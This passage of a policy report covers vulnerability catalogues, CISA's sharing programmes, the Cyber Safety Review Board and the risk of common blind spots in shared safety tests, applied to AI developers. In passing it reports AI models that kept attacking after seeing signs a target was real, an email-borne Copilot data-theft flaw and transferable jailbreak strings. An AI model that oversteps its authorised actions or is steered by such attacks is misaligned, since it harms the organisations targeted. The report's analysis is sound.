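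The maintainers' foundation, Apache, gave the flaw a number, CVE-2021-44228. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a worldwide catalogue that the nonprofit MITRE runs with money from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Hundreds of software makers and other organisations can issue CVE numbers. The standards agency NIST then adds details, such as the flaw's severity and which software versions have it, in its National Vulnerability Database.

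Details of the Log4j flaw became public in December 2021, around the time the maintainers released a corrected version. Their first correction was incomplete, so they released others within days. The flaw's identifier, CVE-2021-44228, made the repair much easier to coordinate. A hospital could ask each of its suppliers about that number, run a scanning tool that looked for the flaw, and install the right update without understanding how the attack worked.

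The board concluded that the flaw had not led to the compromise of critical infrastructure, and that attackers had exploited it less than many experts predicted, CBS News reported. Quick repairs may partly explain this, but most victims had no duty to report an attack, so the board could not have counted them all. Although an update had fixed the flaw, the internet company Cloudflare still listed Log4j among attackers' top targets in December 2023, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024). Some organisations had presumably not installed the update, perhaps because they didn't know a product they had bought contained Log4j.

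### Does a priority list speed up repairs?

More than 40,000 flaws entered the CVE catalogue in 2024, far more than most organisations can fix. Since November 2021, CISA has kept a much shorter list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities, which are flaws that attackers are already using. It added fewer than 200 in 2024. Federal civilian agencies must fix each flaw by a deadline, often two or three weeks after it is listed, and anyone else can use the list to decide what to fix first.

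CISA said in 2023 that federal agencies repaired listed flaws an average of nine days sooner than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on internet-facing systems. Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, found a much larger gap in 2024 across the organisations it monitors, with a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of the list. CISA lists flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and those attacks also attract news coverage and prompt software makers to press their customers to update. Many organisations would have hurried to fix Log4j whether or not CISA had listed it. Both figures also come from organisations with an interest in the result. A better test would follow the same flaw before and after CISA listed it, and compare federal agencies with similar organisations that had no deadline. Bitsight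 did find that federal agencies were more likely than others to meet the deadlines, which suggests the requirement has some effect, though agencies may differ from companies in other ways.

Whatever its effect on speed, the list avoids a problem that England's health service has with its incident reports. CISA picks out the few entries that are already causing harm and requires agencies to take specific action on each one, so organisations don't have to read all 40,000.

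### Warnings sent from machine to machine

Suppose a bank's staff receive an email with a link to a fake login page. The page's address is a threat indicator, a technical detail that other organisations can use to recognise the same attacker. The bank can send it to CISA through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that began in 2016. CISA automatically passes the indicators it receives to certain federal agencies in real time (CISA, 2024). It also sends them to participating companies, state governments and foreign partners, whose systems can then block the page before anyone clicks on it. CISA adds indicators from its own alerts and analysis reports, according to the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation.

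The homeland security department's inspector general (DHS OIG) has reviewed the service several times. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these totals, which include a smaller category of shared defensive measures:

| Year | Indicators shared | Participating organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
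| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The main finding of the inspector general's 2024 review was that indicator sharing fell 93% between 2020 and 2022. Nearly all of the drop from 2021 to 2022 happened because one federal agency, which had been sharing about 9 million indicators, stopped taking part. The Record reported that CISA also had no strategy for recruiting or keeping participants.

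The recovery in 2024 was just as fragile. A cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. If the platform left, the total could collapse again.

The service had trouble giving participants information they could use, even near its peak in 2019 and 2020. DHS OIG (2022) reviewed those years and found that CISA had made limited progress on the quality of the information. What participants received was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. A defender can't tell from an internet address alone what the attacker was trying to do, and the address may go out of date within days because attackers can easily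 move to another.

The ten private organisations that answered the inspector general's questions in 2025 called the service useful and effective. But the inspector general had approached 135 participants, and those who had stopped paying attention to the indicators were probably less likely to reply. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, and the review contains no estimate of how many attacks the service stopped.

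### Why firms take more than they give

Economists had predicted some of this trouble before the service existed. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled firms that decide how much to spend on security and whether to share what they learn. When firms share, each can reach the same level of security at a lower cost by using what the others have found. But each firm does better still if it receives the others' information and withholds its own. If they all reason this way, sharing breaks down and they all spend too little on security. The economists concluded that firms need a further incentive to keep sharing.

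They also found that firms receiving good information spend less on their own security, and can cut spending so much that they end up less secure than before. Whether this happens depends on how useful the shared information is and how much each firm cuts.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). They modelled two competing firms that set both prices and security spending. In their model, sharing and spending reinforce each other, so a firm that shares more also invests more. Sharing is most valuable when customers see the firms' products as close substitutes, and larger firms gain more from it. Better security makes customers more willing to buy and eases the pressure on firms to cut prices. Rivals may therefore share willingly if these gains outweigh the risk that shared information leaks and drives customers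 away.

Both papers are theoretical, and the figures from Automated Indicator Sharing can't show which is right. In 2024, one participant out of 105 supplied most of the indicators, which fits the first model. But a small company may send nothing because it has nothing to send or can't afford staff to do it.

The large AI developers sell similar products to similar customers, so under Gal-Or and Ghose's model they should gain a lot from sharing. Their incentive to share also depends heavily on how customers react to an incident. If a breach by one company's agents makes people distrust all AI agents, every developer has a reason to help prevent the next one. If customers switch to a competitor instead, the developer that had the breach has a reason to keep quiet, and its rivals have less reason to help.

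### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found and changed

An indicator can help a defender block an attacker, but it doesn't explain why the attack worked. The Cyber Safety Review Board was set up to find that out. Its most important case began in 2023, when hackers linked to the Chinese government forged the digital tokens that show an email user has signed in. The law firm Lewis Silkin says they got into email accounts at about 25 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

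The State Department noticed the intrusion and alerted Microsoft, which ran the email service. Other organisations could have blocked the hackers' internet addresses once they knew them, but this would not have fixed the underlying weakness. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 that the company should have retired, and could use it to forge access to other customers' accounts.

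The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the breach "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). The board also got Microsoft to correct its September 2023 account of how the hackers had probably got the key. Microsoft admitted to the board that November that the account was inaccurate, but corrected it publicly only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Anthropic revised its first explanation of this year's breaches without an outside board, but other developers may not.

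The board's effect on Microsoft's security is harder to judge. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) credited the company with significant efforts to improve, including its Secure Future Initiative. Joyce served on the board, so he had seen the evidence but also had a stake in the board's success. Microsoft had announced the initiative in November 2023, before the report appeared, then expanded it in May 2024 and said it was incorporating the board's recommendations. The report probably made the programme broader and harder to abandon, though the breach had already embarrassed Microsoft into acting.

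The board's other reports also had mixed effects. In 2023 it studied Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who took over victims' phone numbers to intercept their security codes. The board urged regulators to make this harder, and the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules about three months later, though the commission had already proposed them in 2021. In 2023 Australia decided to create a similar board. After Log4j, the American board recommended looking into a Cyber Safety Reporting System, which would have encouraged people to send in anonymised reports of exploitable flaws (Lanterman, 2022). This sounds much like NASA's reporting system for pilots. Senator Markey's bill would create something similar.

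The board had serious weaknesses. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for competitors of companies it might investigate. Its deputy chair was a Google executive, although someone else filled that role for the Microsoft review. In March 2023, the homeland security department asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it more powers, but Congress did not.

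The Trump administration could therefore dismiss the board's members without going through Congress. Puri, a critic of the decision, recounts in *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (2026) that the members were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American phone and internet companies, at the time. They never published their findings, so smaller phone companies lost what could have been the most useful account of how the hackers got in. The ROOT CAUSE Act would give a successor board a basis in law.

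### When everyone depends on one catalogue

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its US federal contract to run the CVE catalogue would expire the next day. Existing CVE numbers would have remained usable, but new flaws might have gone without numbers, or companies might have used different names for the same flaw. Security teams around the world faced this risk because the catalogue depended on one country's contract. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and numbering continued.

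NIST's database, by contrast, had already become less useful. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced the number of flaws it analysed, citing growing volume and a change in support from other agencies. New flaws still got CVE numbers, but thousands had no severity score from NIST or standard list of affected products, information that many scanning tools relied on. NIST brought in a contractor and CISA began to supply some of the missing details, but in March 2025 NIST said the backlog was still growing. Submissions had risen by 32% in 2024.

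People have since built alternatives. In April 2025, members of the CVE programme's board set up a foundation that aims to run the catalogue with money from several sources. The European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database the following month. A computer security centre in Luxembourg started a system in which organisations can issue vulnerability numbers without permission from a central body.

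These alternatives make a sudden stop less dangerous, but they could make coordination harder. If a flaw has three numbers, a hospital may fix it under one without realising that the other two refer to the same flaw, or miss a warning that uses a number its scanner doesn't recognise. The European database reduces this risk by listing the CVE number alongside its own.

A shared catalogue is also less dangerous than shared software. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024, whereas NIST's backlog left people with less information but didn't shut anything down. For AI incidents, a common numbering system would let developers, customers and investigators know they were talking about the same failure, without prescribing how to test for it. A government that set one up could fund it from more than one budget and let others keep full copies.

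### Legal protection that keeps expiring

Companies that share indicators in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules and lets competitors exchange threat information without breaking antitrust law. Information they give the government keeps its legal privilege and its status as confidential business information (Brown, 2026, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Companies get the protection whether they use the automated service or report manually, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.

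Congress set the law to expire after ten years and has not agreed on a lasting renewal. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025, was restored in November, and lapsed again briefly at the end of January 2026. A further extension ran to the end of September. The latest one runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law to 2035, but the Senate had not started debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

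It is hard to tell how much the law matters. Brown, whose firm advises companies on such issues, argues that it enabled a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, as part of which the United States shared information with 80 countries. Yet the law's lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law's protection. A permanent lapse could do more damage, since corporate lawyers would have to plan for years without that protection.

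GOLD EAGLE, the government's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, could also suffer if the 2015 cyber information-sharing law lapses. Industry groups wrote in July that the administration had made clear the programme depended on the law, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). They described the programme as a way for companies and agencies to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly. That would help when an AI system discovers a flaw in ordinary software, but it might not when an AI agent misbehaves without an attacker, because the law covers information about cyber threats and defences against them. A developer that wanted to describe such a case would need its lawyers to decide whether the law applied.

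### The reporting rule that has not arrived

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require organisations in fields such as energy, healthcare and finance to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA is supposed to look for trends and share them with defenders. The law also requires CISA to publish anonymised findings every quarter, which would be more frequent than California's yearly summary of AI incidents.

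None of this can start until CISA issues its final rule. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025, then two targets of its own, partly because companies objected to the cost and to overlapping requirements. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was continuing in mid-November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

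CISA may then receive more reports than it can handle. It estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Meanwhile, about 1,000 people have left the agency, according to Starks's *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (2026). In November CISA made a small improvement by adding standard names for attackers' techniques to its voluntary reporting form, so that analysts can spot when two incidents are connected.

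The rule would also leave a gap for AI, because it places the duty to report on the organisation that experiences an incident. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the hospital might have to tell CISA within 72 hours, but the agent's developer might not have to report anything. The hospital would know what the agent had taken but probably not why, and only the developer could check whether its other agents were doing the same thing.

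### How a flaw in an AI model differs

People who work on AI security want more sharing of information and incidents. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible areas of work. This one came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, whose misconfigured tests led to several of this year's breaches, and they disclosed that the company could profit from some of the recommendations.

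Some AI failures fit the existing system well. A flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant could have let an outsider steal a company's data by sending it an email. The flaw got a CVE number, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in 2025. The open internet connection in Irregular's tests was a similar fault, which Irregular could describe exactly and close once somebody had found it.

A model's tendency to do something dangerous may have no equivalent of a software patch. Nobody can identify a line of code that made Anthropic's models keep attacking after they saw signs that a target was real. Retraining usually makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it, as Anthropic found when it tested its newer models. A CVE entry can list the version that fixed a flaw, but an entry for this behaviour would need to give a failure rate and the instructions and tools the model had during the test.

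Models from different companies can also share the same weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou and colleagues used freely available models to find strings of text that got models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots, even though the researchers had no access to those models' internals. Developers could block the published strings, but the method could generate new ones. Unlike Log4j's maintainers, no single developer could fix the problem for everyone. People who have downloaded a model may also keep using the old version, or build products on it, long after its developer releases a safer one.

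This makes it harder to decide when to publish. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it publicly. The deadline pushes the company to act, and users usually have an update by the time attackers learn the details. If a flaw in an AI model can't be reliably fixed, publishing a working jailbreak may help attackers for as long as people use the model. But if researchers keep it secret indefinitely, small developers may never learn that their models have the same weakness. Often the practical substitute for a patch may be to restrict what a model can do, such as by removing an agent's access to email or payments. A warning recommending such a limit could be public from the first day, because a company could follow it without seeing the jailbreak.

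## How could sharing make everyone miss the same danger?

If developers share a test, they will all miss any danger it doesn't detect. Sharing results can have a similar effect if everyone else stops looking because of one reassuring finding. The first problem follows from simple arithmetic, and a software experiment from the 1980s supports it. The evidence for the second comes mostly from computer simulations, and later work suggests that this problem arises only in fairly narrow conditions.

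### Three developers with the same flaw

Suppose three developers' models have the same dangerous flaw. Any one test has a 20% chance of missing it, because the test may never create the situation in which the flaw appears. If all three developers use the same test, there is a 20% chance that they all miss the flaw. Sharing results doesn't help then, because nobody has a warning to share.

Now suppose each developer uses a different test, and the gaps in the tests are unrelated. The chance that all three miss the flaw is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if the developers keep their results to themselves, each still has a 20% chance of missing it, so on average 0.6 developers remain exposed (3 × 0.2), exactly as with the common test. The only difference is that they rarely all miss it at once. About half the time, every test finds the flaw and nobody is exposed. Otherwise, usually only one developer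 is exposed, even though the other two know about the flaw.

If any developer who finds the flaw warns the others, and everyone warned fixes it, developers remain exposed only when all three tests miss it. The average number of exposed developers falls from 0.6 to 0.024. Developers need both different tests and circulation of findings to get this reduction.

Assuming that the gaps are unrelated is optimistic. Suppose that the three tests share a blind spot half the time, and so behave like a single test, and are independent the other half. The chance that all three miss the flaw is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008, or 10.4%.

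| Tests | Results shared? | Chance that all three miss | Average number of developers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common test | Yes or no | 20% | 0.6 |
| Three unrelated tests | No | 0.8% | 0.6 |
| Three unrelated tests | Yes | 0.8% | 0.024 |
| Three tests that share a blind spot half the time | Yes | 10.4% | 0.312 |

These probabilities are invented, but they show that the argument for variety depends on how often the tests miss the same flaws, as well as on how many tests are in use. A common test that missed the flaw only 10% of the time would be slightly better than the three overlapping tests, though much worse than three unrelated ones.

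The example assumes that a test misses the flaw because of a gap in its design, which repeating the test would not fix. But tests also miss things by chance. The breaches in Irregular's tests were so rare that a developer could have run a well-designed test many times and seen none. In that case, three developers running the same test get three separate chances to spot the problem, and sharing one test may work as well as using three different ones.

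### False alarms and false comfort

Using several tests produces more false alarms than using one. Suppose each test raises a false alarm about 5% of safe models. With three unrelated tests, at least one will raise a false alarm about a safe model 14.3% of the time (1 − 0.95³). Once the government circulates that result, all three developers will look for a fault that isn't there.

The developers could agree to act only when at least two tests raise an alarm. This would cut false alarms to about 0.7%, but the chance of ignoring a real flaw would rise from 0.8% to 10.4%, the same as with the shared blind spot. It would be better for the other developers to check their own models after a single alarm, without assuming that the flaw is real.

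A run of good results can also mislead. Suppose that before any testing, the chance that the models have the flaw is one in ten, and that the tests give no false alarms. If all three models pass unrelated tests, the chance falls below 0.1%. If they all pass the same test, it falls only to about 2.2%, because the second and third passes add no information. A regulator that treated three passes on the same test as independent results would be far too confident.

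### Programs that failed together

Engineers have tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. This technique is called N-version or multi-version programming. If the versions fail independently, two programs that each fail once in a thousand cases would fail together only once in a million.

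Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated cases to enter the experiment. Each got a different set, because a shared one might have filtered the same faults out of all the versions. The researchers then ran every version on a million new cases and compared its answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

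Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The common faults the researchers first examined all affected programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain the shared failures.

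Many of the shared faults came from the same misunderstandings. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded its numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Experience did not always prevent such mistakes, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

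About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing may catch one-off slips but miss shared misunderstandings. The second possibility is particularly worrying for AI because, if it holds there too, the dangers that one developer's routine checks miss will often be the ones that everyone else's miss.

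The experiment tested only short programs for a single problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of multi-version programming criticised the work, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. But the original paper claimed only that the technique might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Its figures show that variety helped. In more than nine out of ten cases in which any version failed, only one did, so comparing it with the others would have exposed the error.

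Knight and Leveson thought that software engineers should not leave variety to chance. Hardware designers look for ways several parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent them. An AI developer could similarly choose a second test to detect problems the first cannot. For example, the developer could use one test that checks only what a model did and another that examines the model's written reasoning.

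The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again because AI models can write many versions of a program at little cost. Developers could also use AI to generate many safety tests. But if they all use similar models to write or grade those tests, the tests may share the models' mistakes.

### Why firms might choose the same test anyway

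Even without an official test, each developer may have a good reason to choose the one its competitors use. Suppose there are three developers, and the common test misses a flaw 10% of the time, while each developer's own test would miss it 20% of the time. A developer that compares only these two figures will choose the common test and halve its chance of missing the flaw. But if all three do this, they will all miss the flaw 10% of the time. If they used three independent tests and shared the results, all three tests would miss it only 0.8% of the time. A regulator that assessed each developer separately might approve every choice and still leave the industry more likely to miss the flaw.

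In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found a similar conflict in a model of firms that use algorithms to screen job applicants. If every firm adopts the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even though that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any single firm. For example, every firm may reject a strong applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates, but one of them may notice her if they judge applicants separately. Later theoretical work found that the effect is fairly modest with two firms but can be much larger with many.

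Only one firm can hire a given person full-time, whereas one developer's discovery of a flaw can let all the others fix it too. Separate judgements may therefore be even more valuable in safety testing than in hiring, provided that developers share what they find. A developer with enough resources could also run both tests instead of choosing between them.

### When a shared result ends the search

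Developers with different tests could still miss the same danger if they abandon a line of investigation too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) uses an example from medicine to show how this can happen.

In this example, four researchers are choosing between a new treatment and an established one. Their initial estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two with estimates above half try it, while the other two use the established treatment. The new treatment really is better, but by bad luck both trials weakly suggest that it is worse. Each result is 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. The chance of getting two such misleading results is 16%. When all four see both results, their estimates fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Everyone now prefers the established treatment,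 so nobody tries the new one again and nobody discovers the mistake.

If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment a 56% chance of being better. She would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error. None of the researchers reasons badly, but they can learn about the new treatment only by using it, and the shared results lead them all to stop using it at the same time.

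Zollman then simulated groups of researchers with three main patterns of communication. In the sparsest, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbours' results. In another, the ring had one central member whose results everyone could see. In the third, everyone saw all the results. The ring was the most likely to settle on the better treatment and the fully connected group the least likely, but the fully connected group reached the right answer much faster.

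A public body that published only its own tests would resemble the central member, while one that circulated every developer's results would create something closer to the fully connected group. In Zollman's further simulations of groups of six, reliability depended on how many connections the group had, and it made no clear difference whether some members had many more than others. In this model, a single public source would not by itself make a group unreliable.

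Research on stomach ulcers is often given as a real example. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported that he had examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. He had used a stain that does not show *Helicobacter pylori* well, the bacterium later found to be the main cause of ulcers. According to the usual account, his study led most researchers to abandon the bacterial explanation for decades. Other laboratories that used the same stain could have missed the same bacteria, and if that account is right, those that trusted Palmer's result had little reason to try another stain. However, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) re-examines whether Palmer's study was the main reason, so it is safer to use the case as an illustration than as proof.

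### How narrow are the conditions?

In Zollman's original simulations, the new treatment worked 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, a difference that even large trials can easily miss. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings. They used groups of ten in which each researcher tried a treatment 1,000 times per round. When the new treatment worked 51% of the time, the ring's advantage over the fully connected group was less than two percentage points, and at 52.5% the advantage disappeared.

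Larger groups also had less to gain from limiting communication. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better treatment, while the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

Rosenstock and her colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when learning is difficult, either because the group is small, each round produces little data, or the options are hard to tell apart. In this version of the model, the fully connected group was never more reliable than the ring. They also examined a related model in which researchers sometimes try the option they currently think is worse, and there full sharing worked better if researchers did this often enough. The ring performed better when they did it 5% of the time, and the fully connected group performed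 better when they did it 35% of the time.

They therefore suggested that, rather than withholding results, some researchers could keep investigating an unpopular option, or the group could require more evidence before abandoning one. But in a later version of Zollman's model, researchers who were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree on any answer before the simulation ended. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) considers the same trade-off. Scientists who all run the same tests may miss what other tests would reveal, but keeping them divided can delay agreement on a theory that works.

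### Experiments with people

The researchers in Zollman's model weigh evidence, but people often copy whatever seems to be working. Suppose a group is designing a machine with many interacting parts, and each member copies the best design they can see. In a well-connected group, everyone may soon adopt the first decent design and make small improvements to it. If news travels slowly, some members keep working on other designs, one of which may be much better. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) reports that groups whose members only copied often did worse in its model than people working alone. When members mainly collaborated and combined their perspectives, well-connected groups did best.

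Experiments have given conflicting results. In all 16 competitions on difficult statistical modelling problems, groups in which information spread slowly beat those in which it spread quickly. Participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than the one they had. But in 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16, groups in which information spread quickly did better, even on a problem that researchers had expected to favour slower spread. Sharing also beat working independently, because good solutions could spread through the group.

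*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) may help explain why sharing can have opposite effects. The researchers varied the connections within groups of 16 people solving a complex problem. Groups with dense clusters of connections gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories. For AI, this suggests that circulating accounts of what happened may be safer than circulating a single explanation of why it happened. For example, other developers could have used Anthropic's description of its breaches without accepting its first explanation of them.

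### How well do the models fit AI developers?

AI developers meet some of the conditions under which sharing can backfire. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and serious failures can be so rare that a test easily misses them. A developer that abandons a testing method also stops learning what that method could find. If several companies try an unfamiliar method, find nothing in the first few weeks and share that result, they could all drop the method too early.

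In other ways, developers are better placed than Zollman's researchers. They can use several methods at once and search very large numbers of records, as Anthropic and OpenAI did this year. They can also often check a specific warning directly. A developer that hears about an open internet connection in another company's tests can look for one in its own without having to change its mind about which testing method is best.

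In Zollman's example, sharing does harm when discouraging results persuade people to stop. An incident report usually prompts more investigation, as it did in July when OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its old tests. An all-clear is riskier because it can persuade developers to skip their own tests. Suppose only one of the three developers in the earlier example runs its test, and the other two rely on its clean result to save money. The chance that all three miss the flaw rises from 0.8% back to 20%, even though three different tests are available. A similar problem arises in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model of cybersecurity, where firms that receive good information spend less on their own protection.

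The simulations therefore give little reason to withhold warnings about known dangers. Withholding them might not improve accuracy, and in the meantime other developers might deploy models with the same fault.

However, the simulations leave out the effect of official approval. Zollman's simulated researchers can change methods whenever the evidence changes, and nobody rewards them for keeping one they no longer trust. But if passing an official test helped a developer sell its model or defend itself in court, the developer might keep using the test long after its engineers stopped trusting it.

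## What happened where everyone relied on one official test or standard?

Official tests have failed most clearly where firms could improve their results without becoming safer, and where nobody checked those results against what happened outside the test. An American test of two mortgage companies and a European fuel test for cars both failed this way. But relying on one method is not always a mistake. Much of the world's encrypted data depends on a single standard, AES, and nobody has broken it in practice in the 25 years since the US government published it.

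### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee home loans made by American lenders. By mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to design a stress test, which estimates how much a company would lose in very bad conditions. The two companies had to hold enough capital to absorb the estimated losses.

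*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examined why OFHEO's stress test failed. OFHEO first used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how likely different borrowers were to default. It then assumed ten bad years, in which house prices followed the path they had taken in Texas and three neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. Finally, it calculated the losses on the loans the companies already held or guaranteed.

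The test took effect in 2002. In a paper published by Fannie Mae, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that a company that passed it had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both passed in all 24 quarters up to June 2008, according to the accounts they reported at the time. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

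OFHEO had never updated its estimates. In data from before 2000, people who borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. By the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely. At the end of 2007, OFHEO's model put the two-year default rate on the companies' standard 30-year loans at about 0.5%, but the actual rate was about 2%.

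The test also assumed a milder slump than the one that came, with house prices falling by 11% rather than 18%. In the scenario, prices rose slightly for the first two and a half years, when new loans become more likely to default. The test also ignored loans the companies would take on later. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them.

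Frame and his colleagues calculated that if OFHEO had updated its estimates every quarter, projected losses on the 30-year loans would have exceeded the legal minimum for capital by late 2007, three quarters earlier than with the original model. Adding credit scores, unemployment and more local house prices would have brought this warning forward to the second quarter of 2007. If OFHEO had also assumed a slump as deep as the real one, the warning would have come in 2006. But few people expected such a slump, and forcing the companies to raise a lot of capital quickly might have reduced lending and worsened the crisis.

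The law discouraged OFHEO from changing the test. It required public consultation on the rule and a test specific enough for anyone with the data to run. OFHEO therefore published every equation, and would have had to consult and publish again before making any significant change. Because the companies knew exactly how the test worked, they could take risks it did not measure. They also had less reason to invest in their own risk management, though investors' belief that the government would rescue the companies had the same effect.

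It is hard to know how much of this to blame on publishing the test, because OFHEO was also politically weak. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. It might have been afraid to toughen the test even if the test had been secret.

The companies also had to meet a simpler requirement, a fixed minimum ratio of capital to assets and guarantees. This requirement was usually stricter than the stress test, and the companies reported meeting it too. Having two requirements gave no protection because both were too low. The government suspended both when it took over the companies. By then, Congress had replaced OFHEO with a stronger regulator, which adopted a new capital rule in 2020.

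### Should the Federal Reserve publish its stress test?

A stress test of 19 large American banks in 2009 went much better. Regulators checked the banks' data, published each bank's results, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised the money privately within six months, according to Barr's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve who worked at the Treasury during the crisis, says the government's offer of capital to banks that couldn't raise it themselves was a big part of the success. The test was also new, so banks had little chance to tailor their finances to it.

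The Fed has since made the test annual. It runs its own models on data from the banks and publishes partial descriptions of those models. Since 2020 the results have directly set part of the capital each bank must hold. In December 2024, bank trade associations sued to make the Fed consult the public on its models and scenarios. Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), a law firm, explains that critics regard the models and scenarios as rules, which agencies normally have to open to public comment.

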